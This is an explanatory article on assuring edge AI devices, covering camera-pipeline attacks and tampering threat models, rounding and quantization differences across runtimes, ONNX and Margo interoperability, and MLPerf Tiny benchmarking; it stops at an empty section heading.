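# Edge AI devices: common interfaces, reliability testing and protection against physical tampering

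## What edge AI is and why it is hard to assure

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the device where its data originates. Examples include a phone that transcribes speech without a connection, a heart monitor that raises an alarm, a factory controller that predicts when a part will fail, and a car that steers itself. The device performs inference, which means running a trained model on a new input to get an output. Training, which finds the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes), takes much more computation and usually happens in a data centre. The owner then sends copies of the trained model to the devices.

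Edge AI devices range from microcontrollers that draw very little power, where running models is called TinyML, to cars with several cameras and a much more powerful computer. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in its July 2026 guidance for operators of edge AI, treats local inference as the defining feature. Under that definition a device can still rely on the cloud, and many depend on remote servers for updates or as a fallback. Local inference gives operators quick responses, lower network traffic, some privacy and the ability to work offline. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists its drawbacks as scarce memory, computing power and battery life, more maintenance, and limits on which models a device can run. To make a model fit, engineers often use quantization, which means storing and computing its numbers at low precision, commonly as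 8-bit integers.

In network security, "edge device" instead means equipment on the boundary of an organization's network that outsiders can reach from the internet. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, covers routers, firewalls, load balancers and gateways for private networks. This equipment may contain no AI, and an edge AI device such as a soil sensor with a small neural network may be nowhere near a network boundary.

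Assuring a device means having good evidence that it does what it should, and that evidence must hold for the unit in the field as well as the one in the laboratory. The operator of a cloud model controls the machines, can record inputs and outputs, and can replace the model in one place. Much of this control is lost at the edge. According to Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, customers take over trust decisions that cloud providers used to make, while the model's maker has its property running on someone else's hardware.

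### From light to decision

A single picture, on its way through a camera-equipped car, passes a surprising number of places where something can go wrong.

An attacker can mislead a car's cameras by changing the scene in front of them. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe attacks in which a roadside electronic display shows a fake pedestrian or speed limit, making a car brake or speed up unnecessarily. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a paper on vehicle cameras, distinguishes between tampering with the scene, aiming light into the camera and changing the camera's optics. It examines a scratch on the lens that produces a misleading artefact only when a bright light strikes the damaged spot. Because the scratch stays on the lens, the attacker does not have to be nearby when the artefact appears.

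The image sensor behind a camera's lens is a grid of light-sensitive elements that each build up an electrical charge in proportion to the light. Colour filters restrict each element to red, green or blue. Circuits turn the charges into numbers and send them to the processor along a cable or metal track, which can act as an unintended antenna. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, used radio interference to produce noisy dots and coloured stripes in a camera's pictures without touching its software. They also found a way to detect this using the covered pixels that many sensors have for calibrating black. No light reaches these pixels, so their values should hardly change, and a jump suggests interference. In the laboratory, the method reached an equal error rate as low as 0.027, meaning that at the right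 threshold it missed about 2.7% of attacks and raised false alarms at about the same rate.

A more ordinary risk is that someone installs the wrong part. The MIPI Alliance, an industry body whose camera protocol is common in cars, lists substandard or unauthorized components as a risk alongside malicious changes to image data. It has published a framework for authenticating sensors and protecting their data in transit.

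The processor then corrects the black level, works out the missing colours from neighbouring pixels, and may reduce noise or adjust contrast. Finally it crops or resizes the picture to the shape that the model requires. Resizing sounds harmless. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) gives reason to doubt it, in a medical setting with the same kind of pipeline: the same trained models measured the same ultrasound images with an average error of 49.45 mm when the software simply stretched each image to fit, and 16.59 mm when it kept the proportions and padded the rest. Stretching made every head come out too small. Nobody had attacked anything, and the models were intact. (Resizing was not the whole trouble, either. Even with the best preprocessing, the error on the handheld probe was 6.9 times the error on the hospital's images.)

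The model then runs. The device loads the weights from storage into memory, and a runtime, the software that executes the model, sends the arithmetic to the processor or to an accelerator. An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, built to run neural networks quickly. An old model version, a corrupted weight or a faulty arithmetic routine can spoil the result at this stage, and interference can still spoil it after the model has finished. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) identifies the link between the model and the steering controller as a separate point of attack, along with the scene, the pixels just before the model, and the network. Someone who changes the steering command on that link can make the car steer wrongly even if the model works perfectly.

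### One model, many machines

A laboratory test of the model covers a small part of this chain, on one machine, but the owner then installs the same model on phones, boards and cameras from a dozen makers.

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, tested how consistently one image classifier labels photos from different phones. They fixed five phones in front of a screen in a dark room and had each photograph the same pictures from the same angles. The classifier, with one set of weights, then labelled all the photos. Accuracy was similar across the phones, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of the images, the classifier labelled at least one phone's photo correctly and another's incorrectly.

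Cidon and colleagues varied one element at a time to find the cause. Saving the same raw photos in four file formats produced such a split on 9.66% of them. Developing the raw photos with two image programs, as stand-ins for the image processors inside phones, produced a split on about 14%. When the five phones ran the model on identical files, the researchers found no evidence that processors or operating systems were a significant source of disagreement.

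A study six years later qualifies that last finding. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model, LFM2 2.6B, 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions on an Apple Mac and on a Qualcomm development board, using the same model file and prompts. The Mac scored 69.30% and the board 68.30%, a gap that chance could easily explain. But the two devices gave different answers to 224 of the 1,999 questions that ran, about one in nine. Only the Mac was right on 79 of these, only the board was right on 59, and both gave different wrong answers on the other 86. The overall scores barely reflected these differences because the errors nearly cancelled out.

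The disagreements were not random noise. Michelson and colleagues reran 20 of the changed questions three times on each machine. Each machine's answers were consistent across the reruns, and every disagreement between the machines recurred. Because the machines had different runtimes as well as different chips, the experiment compares two complete systems and cannot show that the processor caused the disagreements.

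A likely cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small term is lost to rounding. Adding the two small terms first gives 1.01. A neural network performs millions of such sums, and *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) describes how a runtime selects different computing routines on different chips, which changes the order of addition. Adding integers involves no rounding, so 8-bit integer arithmetic can remove this source of variation on ARM processors, the most common kind in edge devices. However, the file that Michelson and colleagues ran on both machines was already quantized to 4 bits, so quantization alone does not guarantee consistent results. Other causes are possible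 too. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compared AI accelerators on tens of thousands of models, attributes the inconsistencies mainly to flawed implementations of individual operations, different handling of exceptional values such as "not a number", the scheduling of instructions, and cases that the specification leaves undefined.

Quantization also reduces accuracy by different amounts in different models. On the Mac, going from 16 bits to 4 lowered accuracy by 1.25 percentage points for LFM2 and by 20 points for SmolLM2 1.7B, another small language model. One conversion of a third model, Gemma 3n, failed numerically. Michelson and colleagues warn that a failed run can still return output that looks like an answer, so a careless tester would record a weak model instead of a failed conversion.

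Changes in hardware make edge AI harder to assure. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) points out that devices in industry can stay in service for more than five years, so an owner who updates a model has to account for several generations of hardware at once. An accuracy score from one machine is weak evidence about such a fleet (all the devices of one kind that an operator or maker runs). Comparing individual answers on each type of device would give better evidence, but it takes far more work.

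### Nobody watching

Testing before release matters more because the owner usually cannot see how the model performs afterwards. *Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) explains that people who use a phone do not label its data, so nobody has the correct answers against which to check the model's. The inputs also change, for example when a driving model from the United States is used on roads with Indian signs, when the weather changes, or when a microphone or lens wears out.

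The Nazar system monitors models on phones without needing to know the correct answers. Each phone compares the model's confidence in its output with a threshold and reports the result to a server, along with details such as place, time and model version. The phone also uploads a small sample of its inputs, 1% by default. The server looks for causes of low confidence that many devices share and sends out a model adapted to each cause. On photos taken from cars in European cities, Nazar raised accuracy by an average of 15% over existing methods.

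The design needs a meaningful confidence score and a network connection, which edge devices do not always have. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that any single detection is noisy, which is why they pool detections from many devices. Cidon and colleagues had found that when phones disagreed about an image, their confidence was almost the same for right labels as for wrong ones. Microsoft notes that devices working offline cannot count on live detection, new policies or the withdrawal of credentials, so they must run checks locally or postpone risky operations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that offline operation delays repairs, and that an autonomous system may act before any human can step in.

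This kind of monitoring also depends on accurate reports from the device. Someone who controls the software on a phone or camera can make it report any confidence scores they like.

### A device that a stranger can take away

A camera on a pole or a sensor in a field may be secured only by a bracket and screws, without the locks and guards that protect a data centre. In September 2026, *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reported that hackers had extracted the software from a surveillance camera made by Flock.

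An attacker who has the device in hand can use methods that a remote attacker cannot. They can read the storage chip or connect to a debug interface that engineers left in place for repairs. If those fail, they can use side channels, which are physical effects of a computation that leak information, such as power use or electromagnetic emissions. Measuring these effects while the chip works may reveal a secret key, or even a model's weights, without reading the memory. A more forceful method is fault injection, in which the attacker deliberately disturbs the chip, for instance through its supply voltage, so that it makes an error at a useful moment and perhaps skips a security check.

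The loss usually affects more than one device. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, stresses that an attacker with a copy of the model can take their time finding inputs that mislead it, then use them against every other device that runs it. Such inputs often also mislead different models built for the same task.

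How much any of this should worry an operator depends on who the attacker is. Oesch and colleagues distinguish four profiles by the access each one has:

- **A1, query access.** The attacker chooses what the device senses or receives, and observes its normal outputs.
- **A2, software control.** The attacker controls an application, a driver or the operating system, but not the device's protected area.
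- **A3, possession of a device.** The attacker can read storage, use debug interfaces, measure power or emissions, and attempt limited fault injection.
- **A4, laboratory access.** The attacker can also open the chip's packaging and place probes on the circuits inside.

The profiles do not form a strict ranking. An A2 attacker can trigger some faults from software alone, and an A3 attacker does not automatically control the protected area of the device in hand. Some attacks do not fit the profiles neatly. For example, someone who beams interference at a camera cable neither possesses the device nor controls its software, but can do more than an ordinary A1 attacker because the interference changes data inside the device. Oesch and colleagues also treat theft of software-signing keys and compromise of the supply chain separately. The profiles are still useful, because a claim that a device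 is "secure" means little unless it specifies the profile and the attacker's budget of queries or measurements, time, equipment and captured devices.

### Five goals, and a road sign

A security claim also has to specify which security goal the device meets. Oesch and colleagues distinguish five goals, and most protective techniques in this field serve only one or two of them.

Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot obtain the model or its keys. One common tool is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor isolated from the rest of the device's software, including the operating system. A TEE is designed mainly to stop A2 attackers and may not stop an A3 attacker with a power probe.

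Integrity means that the model, its configuration and its updates are the ones the owner approved. Secure boot helps ensure this by allowing the device to run only software with an approved signature at start-up, with each stage checking the next. All these checks depend on the root of trust, which is the hardware and the first code that runs. If the root of trust is faulty, nothing that depends on it can be trusted.

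Correct execution means that the device performs the approved computation from input to output. Having an approved file in storage does not establish this. In remote attestation, a device sends a distant party signed evidence of what hardware and software it is running. This gives the owner more assurance, but the evidence describes one moment and may leave out the accelerator. Microsoft distinguishes attestation, which concerns the platform, from provenance, the record of where a model came from and how it was built, which concerns what the platform loads. Either the platform or the model can be compromised while the other is sound.

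Robustness means that the model keeps working correctly when given misleading inputs. Oesch and colleagues also include protection of the training data. The last goal is fleet recovery, the ability to contain a compromise and restore the remaining devices. This is difficult because an owner can cut a stolen device off from future updates and keys but cannot take back weights that have already leaked.

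A device can fully meet one of these goals and fail another. Gupta and Passerone report an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80 km/h. Encrypted weights, signed software and error-free arithmetic would give a car running that classifier confidentiality, integrity and correct execution, but the car would still get the wrong speed limit, and an auditor who inspected only the chip would miss the problem.

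Oesch and colleagues call the goals independent, and it is true that achieving one does not achieve the next. But failing at one can make another harder to meet. If the weights leak, for example, confidentiality is lost and attacks on robustness become easier across the whole fleet.

Researchers have not studied these goals equally. Among the 71 studies from 2019 to 2025 that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about a quarter of the attack papers concern model theft, and half of the proposed defences address it. Roughly a third of the attack papers concern misleading inputs, but the review found no papers on defending against them. The review covers only on-device inference. There is a large general literature on robust models, but little of it has had to work within the memory and battery limits of a camera.

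## Common interfaces for models and devices: ONNX and Margo

Running the same model on devices from different makers requires a format that all the devices can read. A common choice is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open file format for trained models. Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow each store models in their own way, and ONNX's maintainers present it as a way to avoid being locked in to one framework and its tools. About half of the respondents to a survey in *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) used ONNX.

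### From graph to instructions

An ONNX file describes a network as a graph. Each node calls an operator, a defined operation such as multiplying two matrices, rounding, or finding the largest value. Tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions, pass from node to node. The file stores the weights as named constant tensors, and each node refers to its inputs by name.

A simple classifier might multiply its input by a matrix of weights, add a constant to each result and replace negative results with zero. It might then do the same with more weights and finish with ArgMax, the operator that returns the position of the largest score. ONNX's specification forbids cycles in the graph and requires each node to come after the nodes whose results it uses, so a program can run the nodes in the order they are listed.

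Operator definitions change as frameworks add features, so ONNX numbers its operator sets, and each model lists the sets it uses. A runtime must support all the operators in those sets or reject the model. By 2023 the maintainers had published 18 numbered sets, with 149 operators added and 217 updates to existing ones.

The ONNX format does not determine how a runtime runs a model. One runtime may read the graph and call a prepared routine for each node, another may translate the whole graph into source code, and a chip maker may build some operators into hardware. According to ONNX's guide for runtime developers, most runtimes will likely convert the model into an existing framework's representation and let that framework run it.

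A compiler puts the graph through more stages. *Fix Round op to use ties-to-even* (Jeong, 2026) traces how Apache TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks, handles ONNX's Round operator. TVM replaces Round with its own rounding operation, then with a routine from its tensor library, then with a lower-level instruction. It passes that instruction to LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit that produces machine code for a particular processor. For each replacement, a programmer has decided that the new operation means the same as the old one.

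*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail in a model's description. The paper comes from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory.

The least detailed description of a model gives only the mathematics, as if numbers had unlimited precision. A more detailed one specifies the number format of each value and what happens when a result does not fit. For example, an 8-bit signed integer runs from −128 to 127, so it cannot represent 128, and a chip that adds 1 to 127 might stay at 127 or wrap round to −128. A description can also fix the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential. The most detailed kind also assigns each operation to a piece of hardware and specifies how to round the result. Devices that match in all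 these respects give bit-for-bit identical results.

ONNX defines the mathematics of a model's operators, although Valot and colleagues find that some definitions lack critical details. It records number formats but does not generally define what happens when a result falls outside the range. It leaves the order of additions and the use of hardware to the runtime's developers, because chips differ in how many numbers they can process at once and no single order of additions suits all of them.

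The specification treats a model as a function without memory, so repeated runs on the same input should give the same output. In Michelson and colleagues' experiment, each of the two machines gave consistent outputs across runs, but the outputs differed between the machines.

### A tie decided by rounding

A small difference in how software implements one operator can change a model's answer, even when the weights and input are the same. Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 2.5 for "pedestrian" and 2.6 for "cyclist", rounds both scores and picks the larger, with ties going to pedestrian because it comes first in the list of classes. If the software follows a common rule and rounds halves to the nearest even integer, the scores become 2 and 3, and the answer is cyclist. If it rounds halves up, both scores become 3, and the answer is pedestrian.

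Under ONNX's current rules, the answer is cyclist. ONNX's *Round* operator rounds halves to the nearest even integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. In a tie, *ArgMax* returns the first position unless the model's builder sets an option to return the last. This tie rule was added in version 12 of the operator set. Earlier definitions did not cover ties, so a runtime could have chosen either class.

ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's engine, rounds halves to the nearest even number, as the format requires. TVM did not do so on ordinary processors until April 2026. A user, dutZ1855, had reported that it turned 0.5 into 1 where ONNX requires 0, and Jeong's correction lists 2.5 becoming 3. The cause was LLVM's standard rounding instruction, which rounds halves away from zero. On graphics chips that TVM reaches through the browser interface WebGPU, the corresponding instruction already rounded halves to even. Before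 the fix, the same compiler could therefore have produced "pedestrian" on a processor and "cyclist" on such a graphics chip.

Other software gives developers a choice or follows another rule. *Round* in OpenVINO, Intel's runtime, can round halves either to the nearest even number or away from zero. *Rounding operators*, fdwr's proposal for a web standard, lists nine rounding rules and notes that JavaScript's built-in function uses neither of the two most common ones. That function rounds halves up, so −2.5 becomes −2, while TVM's old behaviour gave −3.

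Quantized networks round values constantly, although few networks round their scores just before choosing a class. ONNX's *QuantizeLinear* converts a value to a low-precision integer by dividing it by a scale, rounding the result to the nearest integer (halves go to the even one), adding an offset and clipping to the permitted range. With a scale of 0.5 and no offset, inputs of 1.25 and 1.3 become 2.5 and 2.6 after division, then round to 2 and 3, so the classifier's problem can also occur in the middle of a network.

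The difficulty remains with integer arithmetic, because a layer's sums build up in a 32-bit total that the runtime has to round when scaling it back to 8 bits. Google's TensorFlow Lite runtime for phones and its version for microcontrollers contain two rounding methods. Single rounding rounds only the final result. Double rounding also rounds at an intermediate step, so a number can end up rounded the wrong way. For example, 2.46 rounds to 2, but rounding it first to 2.5 and then rounding halves up gives 3.

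In *Standardize TFLM Reference Kernels to Single Rounding Requantization*, the contributor veblush writes that double rounding leaves about 1.8% of results off by one. Developers typically check a model on a computer with single rounding and then install it on a microcontroller with double rounding, where its accuracy may drop unexpectedly. TensorFlow Lite gained single rounding in 2021, but its developers did not make it the default because they worried about regressions.

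TensorFlow Lite uses double rounding because its designers worked backwards from the Arm processor instructions they wanted to use, according to a developer in the forum thread *TFLite Rounding*.

Even a single version of the software can use both rounding methods. In *Mixed rounding behavior in quantized model using TFL Interpreter*, a user describes a script that built a tiny 8-bit model for each of seven operators. The script searched for inputs on which single and double rounding give different results, then recorded which result TensorFlow 2.21.0 returned. Averages, fully connected layers and ordinary convolutions (layers that slide small filters across an image) rounded once. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, rounded twice.

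This makes the results harder to match elsewhere. Arm's *CMSIS NN*, a library for small processors, is meant to match TensorFlow Lite's reference routines bit for bit, and it follows the microcontroller version where the two versions differ. But its rounding switch applies to all operators at once, so it cannot reproduce the mixture the user found.

Two parts of a single chip can give different results for the same reason. NeuralBlue, in *iMX8 MPlus*, asked why a quantized image classifier's results differed between the main processor and the neural accelerator of an NXP chip. NXP's support staff explained that the main processor uses 32-bit registers and rounds twice, whereas the accelerator keeps a 48-bit intermediate result and avoids the double rounding error. They recommended comparing accuracy on a larger dataset instead of one example. That comparison can show whether either part performs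 badly overall, but it would not reveal offsetting errors like those in Michelson and colleagues' experiment.

### When the differences stay small

Valot and colleagues studied whether a model keeps its verified properties when it moves from a training framework to an aircraft computer. Draft European aviation guidance asks developers to show that it does. The researchers worked out how much difference a designer can tolerate, because they consider bit-for-bit equality a hard constraint on development, although it would be sufficient.

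The simplest version of their method uses the worst error on a set of test inputs:

worst error of installed model ≤ worst error of trained model + largest difference between the two models

If the designer has set a limit and the trained model stays below it, the installed copy can differ from the trained model by up to the remaining gap. One example model, which estimates a helicopter's weight, had a worst error of 0.55 against a limit of 1.0, so its installed copy could differ by a little under 0.45. Other quality measures allowed smaller differences, the strictest only 0.008.

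The researchers then ran the weight estimator on 4,288 test samples. On an embedded PowerPC processor, at the original 32-bit precision, no output differed from the trained model's by more than 0.0000007, less than a ten-thousandth of the allowed difference. They tested lower precision on an Intel server, where standard 16-bit floating point gave acceptable differences of up to 0.003. Both 12-bit integers and bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, failed with differences of up to 0.02. A second model, which computes loads on the aircraft, also passed on the PowerPC, using code from two generators.

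These differences are tiny compared with the disagreements in the earlier experiments, probably in large part because the models produce different types of output. The helicopter model returns a number, so a slight rounding error changes the result slightly. A classifier outputs one of several labels, so a slight error can change the label when the top scores are close. A language model also uses each word it generates to calculate the next. In addition, Valot and colleagues switched off compiler optimizations, while the phones and boards in the other studies ran software built for speed. The disagreements between the phones in Cidon and colleagues' study are not comparable, because they arose mostly before the photos reached the model.

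The helicopter result therefore supports the limited conclusion that a model can move to a very different processor almost unchanged if this is done with care and at full precision. Valot and colleagues measured the differences only on test inputs and left a proof for other inputs to future research.

The move also took more manual work than one might expect with an exchange format. The researchers had to alter the exported ONNX files because the existing code generators could not use them as they were. None of the generators they considered supported the operator that lets the weight estimator carry information from one moment to the next, so they rebuilt that model by hand in a separate design tool.

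### Conformance tests and a stricter profile

ONNX has a test suite for runtimes. A node test runs one operator on an input and compares the runtime's output with the expected output. A model test does the same with a whole model. The suite also helps to define the format, because ONNX's documentation lists tests and written descriptions as the two ways to specify an operator's behaviour. According to a note to contributors in the test documentation, adding more test cases is the only way to ensure that definitions are unambiguous. Running the suite is voluntary, though ONNX strongly encourages it.

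Results vary widely on ONNX's *Backend Scoreboard*. On 4 May 2026, ONNX Runtime scored 85.00% and tract, another runtime, scored 33.17%. emx-onnx-cgen, which generates C code for embedded processors, scored 97.70%. In February, its maker, emmtrix, had reported in *New Release* (2026) that it passed 1,416 of 1,802 tests, or 79%.

A runtime may score low because it lacks some operators, rather than because it computes them wrongly. Tract supported only 109 of 201 operators. The total score does not show how a runtime performs on the operators and number formats in a buyer's own model, which is the information the buyer needs.

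A test report without failures also needs careful reading, because some tests may have been skipped. When Apache TVM's developers added ONNX's tests to their project, they recorded 388 passes, 3,216 skipped tests and no failures. They had included only operators that already passed all their tests. The skipped tests included those for the remaining operators and test variants for Nvidia graphics chips.

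According to ONNX's security documentation, a model file can pass ONNX's checker and still contain nodes that violate the specification. Loading a model does not run the checker, so a developer who wants the check has to run it separately.

ONNX once had a working group for edge and mobile devices. Its job was to identify the operators that every phone and small connected device must support, and to contribute compatibility tests. ONNX's *Working Groups* lists the group as stopped since January 2020.

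A newer group, SONNX (Safe ONNX), is addressing the ambiguities for safety-critical uses such as aircraft. *Proposition stage IRT* (2025), an internship notice from the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, names the institute and Airbus as the group's joint leaders. Other members include Thales, ONERA and the Portuguese company Critical Software. The group plans to produce a profile, a more precise and restricted way of using ONNX. Jenn's 2026 conference talk, *SONNX*, described the aim as meeting industrial and safety requirements without diverging from the standard.

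The group first writes a document for each operator that gives its meaning in words, mathematics and examples, and lists any restrictions on its inputs. Researchers then write a formal version in Why3, a tool for proving properties of programs. This version has an abstract specification of the mathematics and a concrete specification of a program that works on C data structures. They prove that the program implements the mathematics and extract C code from the program. SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* presents this work for a selection of operators and specifies logistic regression, a very simple classifier, as a network.

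The companion paper *Dependable AI*, from Critical Software, covers the graph as a whole. It describes an abstract definition that does not specify a single course of execution, and a concrete implementation that the researchers have proved deterministic and correct. The proof would not extend to faster versions, such as those for accelerators, so developers would still need to test them and could use the verified code as a reference.

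SONNX has progressed since January 2025, when *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) called the working group "still embryonic". Conferences accepted both papers in 2026. But ONNX as a whole still had no formal semantics in May 2026, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which presents a standard language for stating the properties a network should satisfy. Verified code exists for a selection of operators, but a finished profile that suppliers could build to is still a long way off.

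### Installing software on other makers' devices

A portable model still has to be installed on the device, along with the program that uses it. A factory with controllers from four manufacturers has often needed four management systems and four ways to package an application. Margo is an initiative to replace these with one interface. The Linux Foundation announced it in April 2024, with ABB, Capgemini, Microsoft, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens among the founders.

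Margo standardizes how applications, devices and fleet management software interact. A supplier packages an application in containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs, and adds a description of the application's requirements and settings. The management software specifies which applications each device should run. The device installs any that are missing and reports its status. Margo's founders promised an open specification, a reference implementation and a toolkit for testing compliance.

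The 2805 series from the engineering association IEEE covers edge computing nodes more generally. Its parts address how a node manages itself, how it collects, filters and buffers data, and how it works with the cloud on machine learning. The machine learning part is the closest to edge AI because it covers how to divide work between a cloud with ample computing power and a device with little.

Margo and ONNX solve separate problems and can work together. A Margo package could contain an ONNX model and the runtime that executes it, so that controllers from different manufacturers run the same software. The controllers would still have different processors, and a package that uses an accelerator would depend on that accelerator's driver. A successful installation therefore does not guarantee that the model's outputs match those on another device.

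The membership list shows that large, competing suppliers see some value in a common interface, but it is weak evidence of adoption. Better evidence would be products from several makers that pass the same compliance tests and run under one management system in a working factory.

### Does interoperability make devices safer?

Supporters of common interfaces expect shared tests to expose faults, replaceable parts to let owners leave a bad supplier, and patches to arrive faster. The rounding bug in TVM is good evidence for the first claim. The user who found it could cite a written rule and ran one ONNX file through several runtimes. Jeong then added a test that compares TVM with ONNX Runtime on exact halves. By contrast, TensorFlow Lite's developers had two rounding methods in their own code and no outside rule to decide between them, and the discrepancy lasted for years. Common interfaces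 also make it easier to compare results from speed benchmarks such as MLPerf and the evidence that devices supply for remote attestation.

NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024) argues for replaceable parts with an example about web browsers. The security company wrote the report for Google, which has a commercial interest in how device makers integrate AI. In the example, an organization whose browser has a newly discovered flaw could switch temporarily to another, unless dependence on one vendor makes switching difficult. NCC Group expects similar problems with AI services built into devices, but acknowledges that it had not yet seen these risks materialize in AI.

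The browser comparison is limited because a model may give different answers when a camera's owner changes the runtime, whereas a web page should show the same content in any browser. Valot and colleagues' hand-built conversion also shows that a replacement may not be ready when an owner needs it. An owner who wants a spare runtime for emergencies should install it on test devices beforehand and compare its answers with those of the current one.

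Faster patching is the least certain benefit. A common management interface can speed up the distribution of a patch because the operator no longer needs a separate procedure for each maker, but writing the patch may still require work from many companies. For example, veblush's plan to standardize rounding in TensorFlow Lite's microcontroller version requires coordination with suppliers of optimized routines, including Arm and Cadence. A patch can also change the outputs of a model that someone has already tested and approved, which is a reason to retest the model before installing the patch.

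The main security objection to common interfaces is that a shared flaw can expose every device at once. NCC Group lists uniformity among the dangers of lock-in and cites the backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a data-compression tool. Linux distributions used different versions, and not all had adopted the compromised ones, which limited the damage. But XZ Utils is open-source software that many independent distributions had chosen to share, so openness did not prevent the danger.

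The number of devices running the same code therefore matters more than whether they use the same format. ONNX allows many independent runtimes, so a fleet can have a common format and varied software. The software can still become uniform if every maker adopts the most convenient runtime, or if different runtimes rely on the same library to read model files. Keeping several runtimes in a fleet costs money, since the owner must test and patch each one. It also doesn't protect against a weakness in the model itself, since every runtime uses the same weights.

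A common format can also hold back new hardware. ONNX lets makers add their own operators, but a model that uses them will run only where the runtime supports them. Requiring identical results creates another problem, because new hardware must then copy the rounding of existing systems. In *Rounding differences between TF and gemmlowp*, Palangpour (2017), who wanted to build a library for new hardware, found that TensorFlow appeared to round halves up while gemmlowp, Google's library for low-precision arithmetic, rounded them away from zero. To match either one exactly, the new library would have had to adopt its rounding rule. NXP's accelerator would likewise have to imitate the main processor's double rounding to match it bit for bit, even though the accelerator's own arithmetic is more accurate.

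For most devices, it makes more sense to define each operator clearly and test it against a tolerance than to require bit-identical outputs. The tolerance has to depend on how the device uses the output. An error of 0.003 was acceptable for the helicopter's weight estimate, but it could reverse a classifier's decision between two nearly equal scores.

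## Shared tests of speed, accuracy and robustness: MLPerf and ISO/IEC 24029

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast AI hardware and software can run a trained model at a required accuracy. MLCommons, an industry consortium, develops the benchmarks and publishes the results. The benchmarks allow devices to round numbers differently, as long as enough of their answers across the whole test are right. ISO/IEC 24029, a two-part publication from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers robustness, which here means whether a neural network's answer stays the same when its input changes.

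MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* lists separate test suites for edge machines, phones, cars and the "tiny" class of microcontrollers. They are mainly for choosing hardware. MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive* says the suite for cars is meant to be used when a buyer asks suppliers for information and quotations.

### Testing a microcontroller

MLPerf Tiny covers chips that typically run at 10 to 250 megahertz and can perform inference on less than 50 milliwatts. Each test fixes a task, a dataset, a reference model and a minimum quality. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* gives the current minimums:

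| Task | Test data | Minimum quality |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | Recordings of spoken words | 90% correct |
| Person detection | Photographs of 96 × 96 pixels | 80% correct |
| Image classification | Photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes | 85% correct |
| Anomaly detection | Sounds of toy cars | AUC of 0.85 |
| Streaming wake word | 20 minutes of noisy audio | At most 8 false alarms and 8 misses |

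AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen abnormal sound a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. The minimums are low enough that a chip could misclassify one photograph in five and still pass the person-detection test. That error rate is acceptable for comparing chips but would be poor in a doorbell camera.

The submitter converts the reference model to run on the chip. In the closed division, they can choose the quantization, compiler, runtime and hardware, but they cannot change the training data or the network's design, or prune the network (remove some of its weights). The model must stay mathematically equivalent to the reference. Like an ONNX file, this requirement fixes the mathematics but not the order of additions or the hardware. A quantized model is only approximately equivalent, since 8-bit weights approximate the originals, and the minimum accuracy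 limits how rough the approximation can be. The open division allows other models and retraining, so a fast result there may come from a network that is easier to run rather than a better chip.

During the test, the device receives its inputs over a simple serial link. Most tests use a single-stream load, in which the device finishes one input before it gets the next, and measure latency, the time per inference. Keyword spotting also has an offline mode, in which all the inputs are available at the start, that measures throughput, the number of inputs processed per second. Latency matters more for a device that has to react to events, while throughput matters more for one that processes stored recordings.

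Measuring energy is optional. In the most recent round for microcontrollers, in September 2025, MLCommons (2025) published 70 results from four submitters, including 27 power results.

That round also introduced the streaming test, which is closer to real use than the others. An interface board feeds the device a synthesized recording in which the word "Marvin" occurs 50 times among music, speech and traffic noise. The device sends a pulse through one of its pins whenever it detects the word, and the detection counts only if it comes within one second of the word's end. Another pin shows when the processor is active. The board uses this signal to calculate the duty cycle, the percentage of time the processor is busy, while a monitor measures the energy used.

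A device can miss eight of the 50 words and still pass, although another MLCommons page sets the limit at seven. It can also raise eight false alarms in 20 minutes, or 24 an hour. Most owners would not accept that rate from a speaker, but the test recording is deliberately noisy.

The duty cycle matters because a listening device spends most of its life waiting. Suppose a chip uses 10 milliwatts when active and 0.1 when idle, and is active 2% of the time:

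average power = 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.298 milliwatts

Idling accounts for about a third of this energy use, and a test that measured only inference would miss it. MLCommons acknowledges that its earlier energy measurements did not reflect this pattern of use. The earlier tests also left feature extraction, which turns raw sound into the numbers the network takes as input, to the host computer, whereas a real device usually has to do this itself.

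### Reading a result

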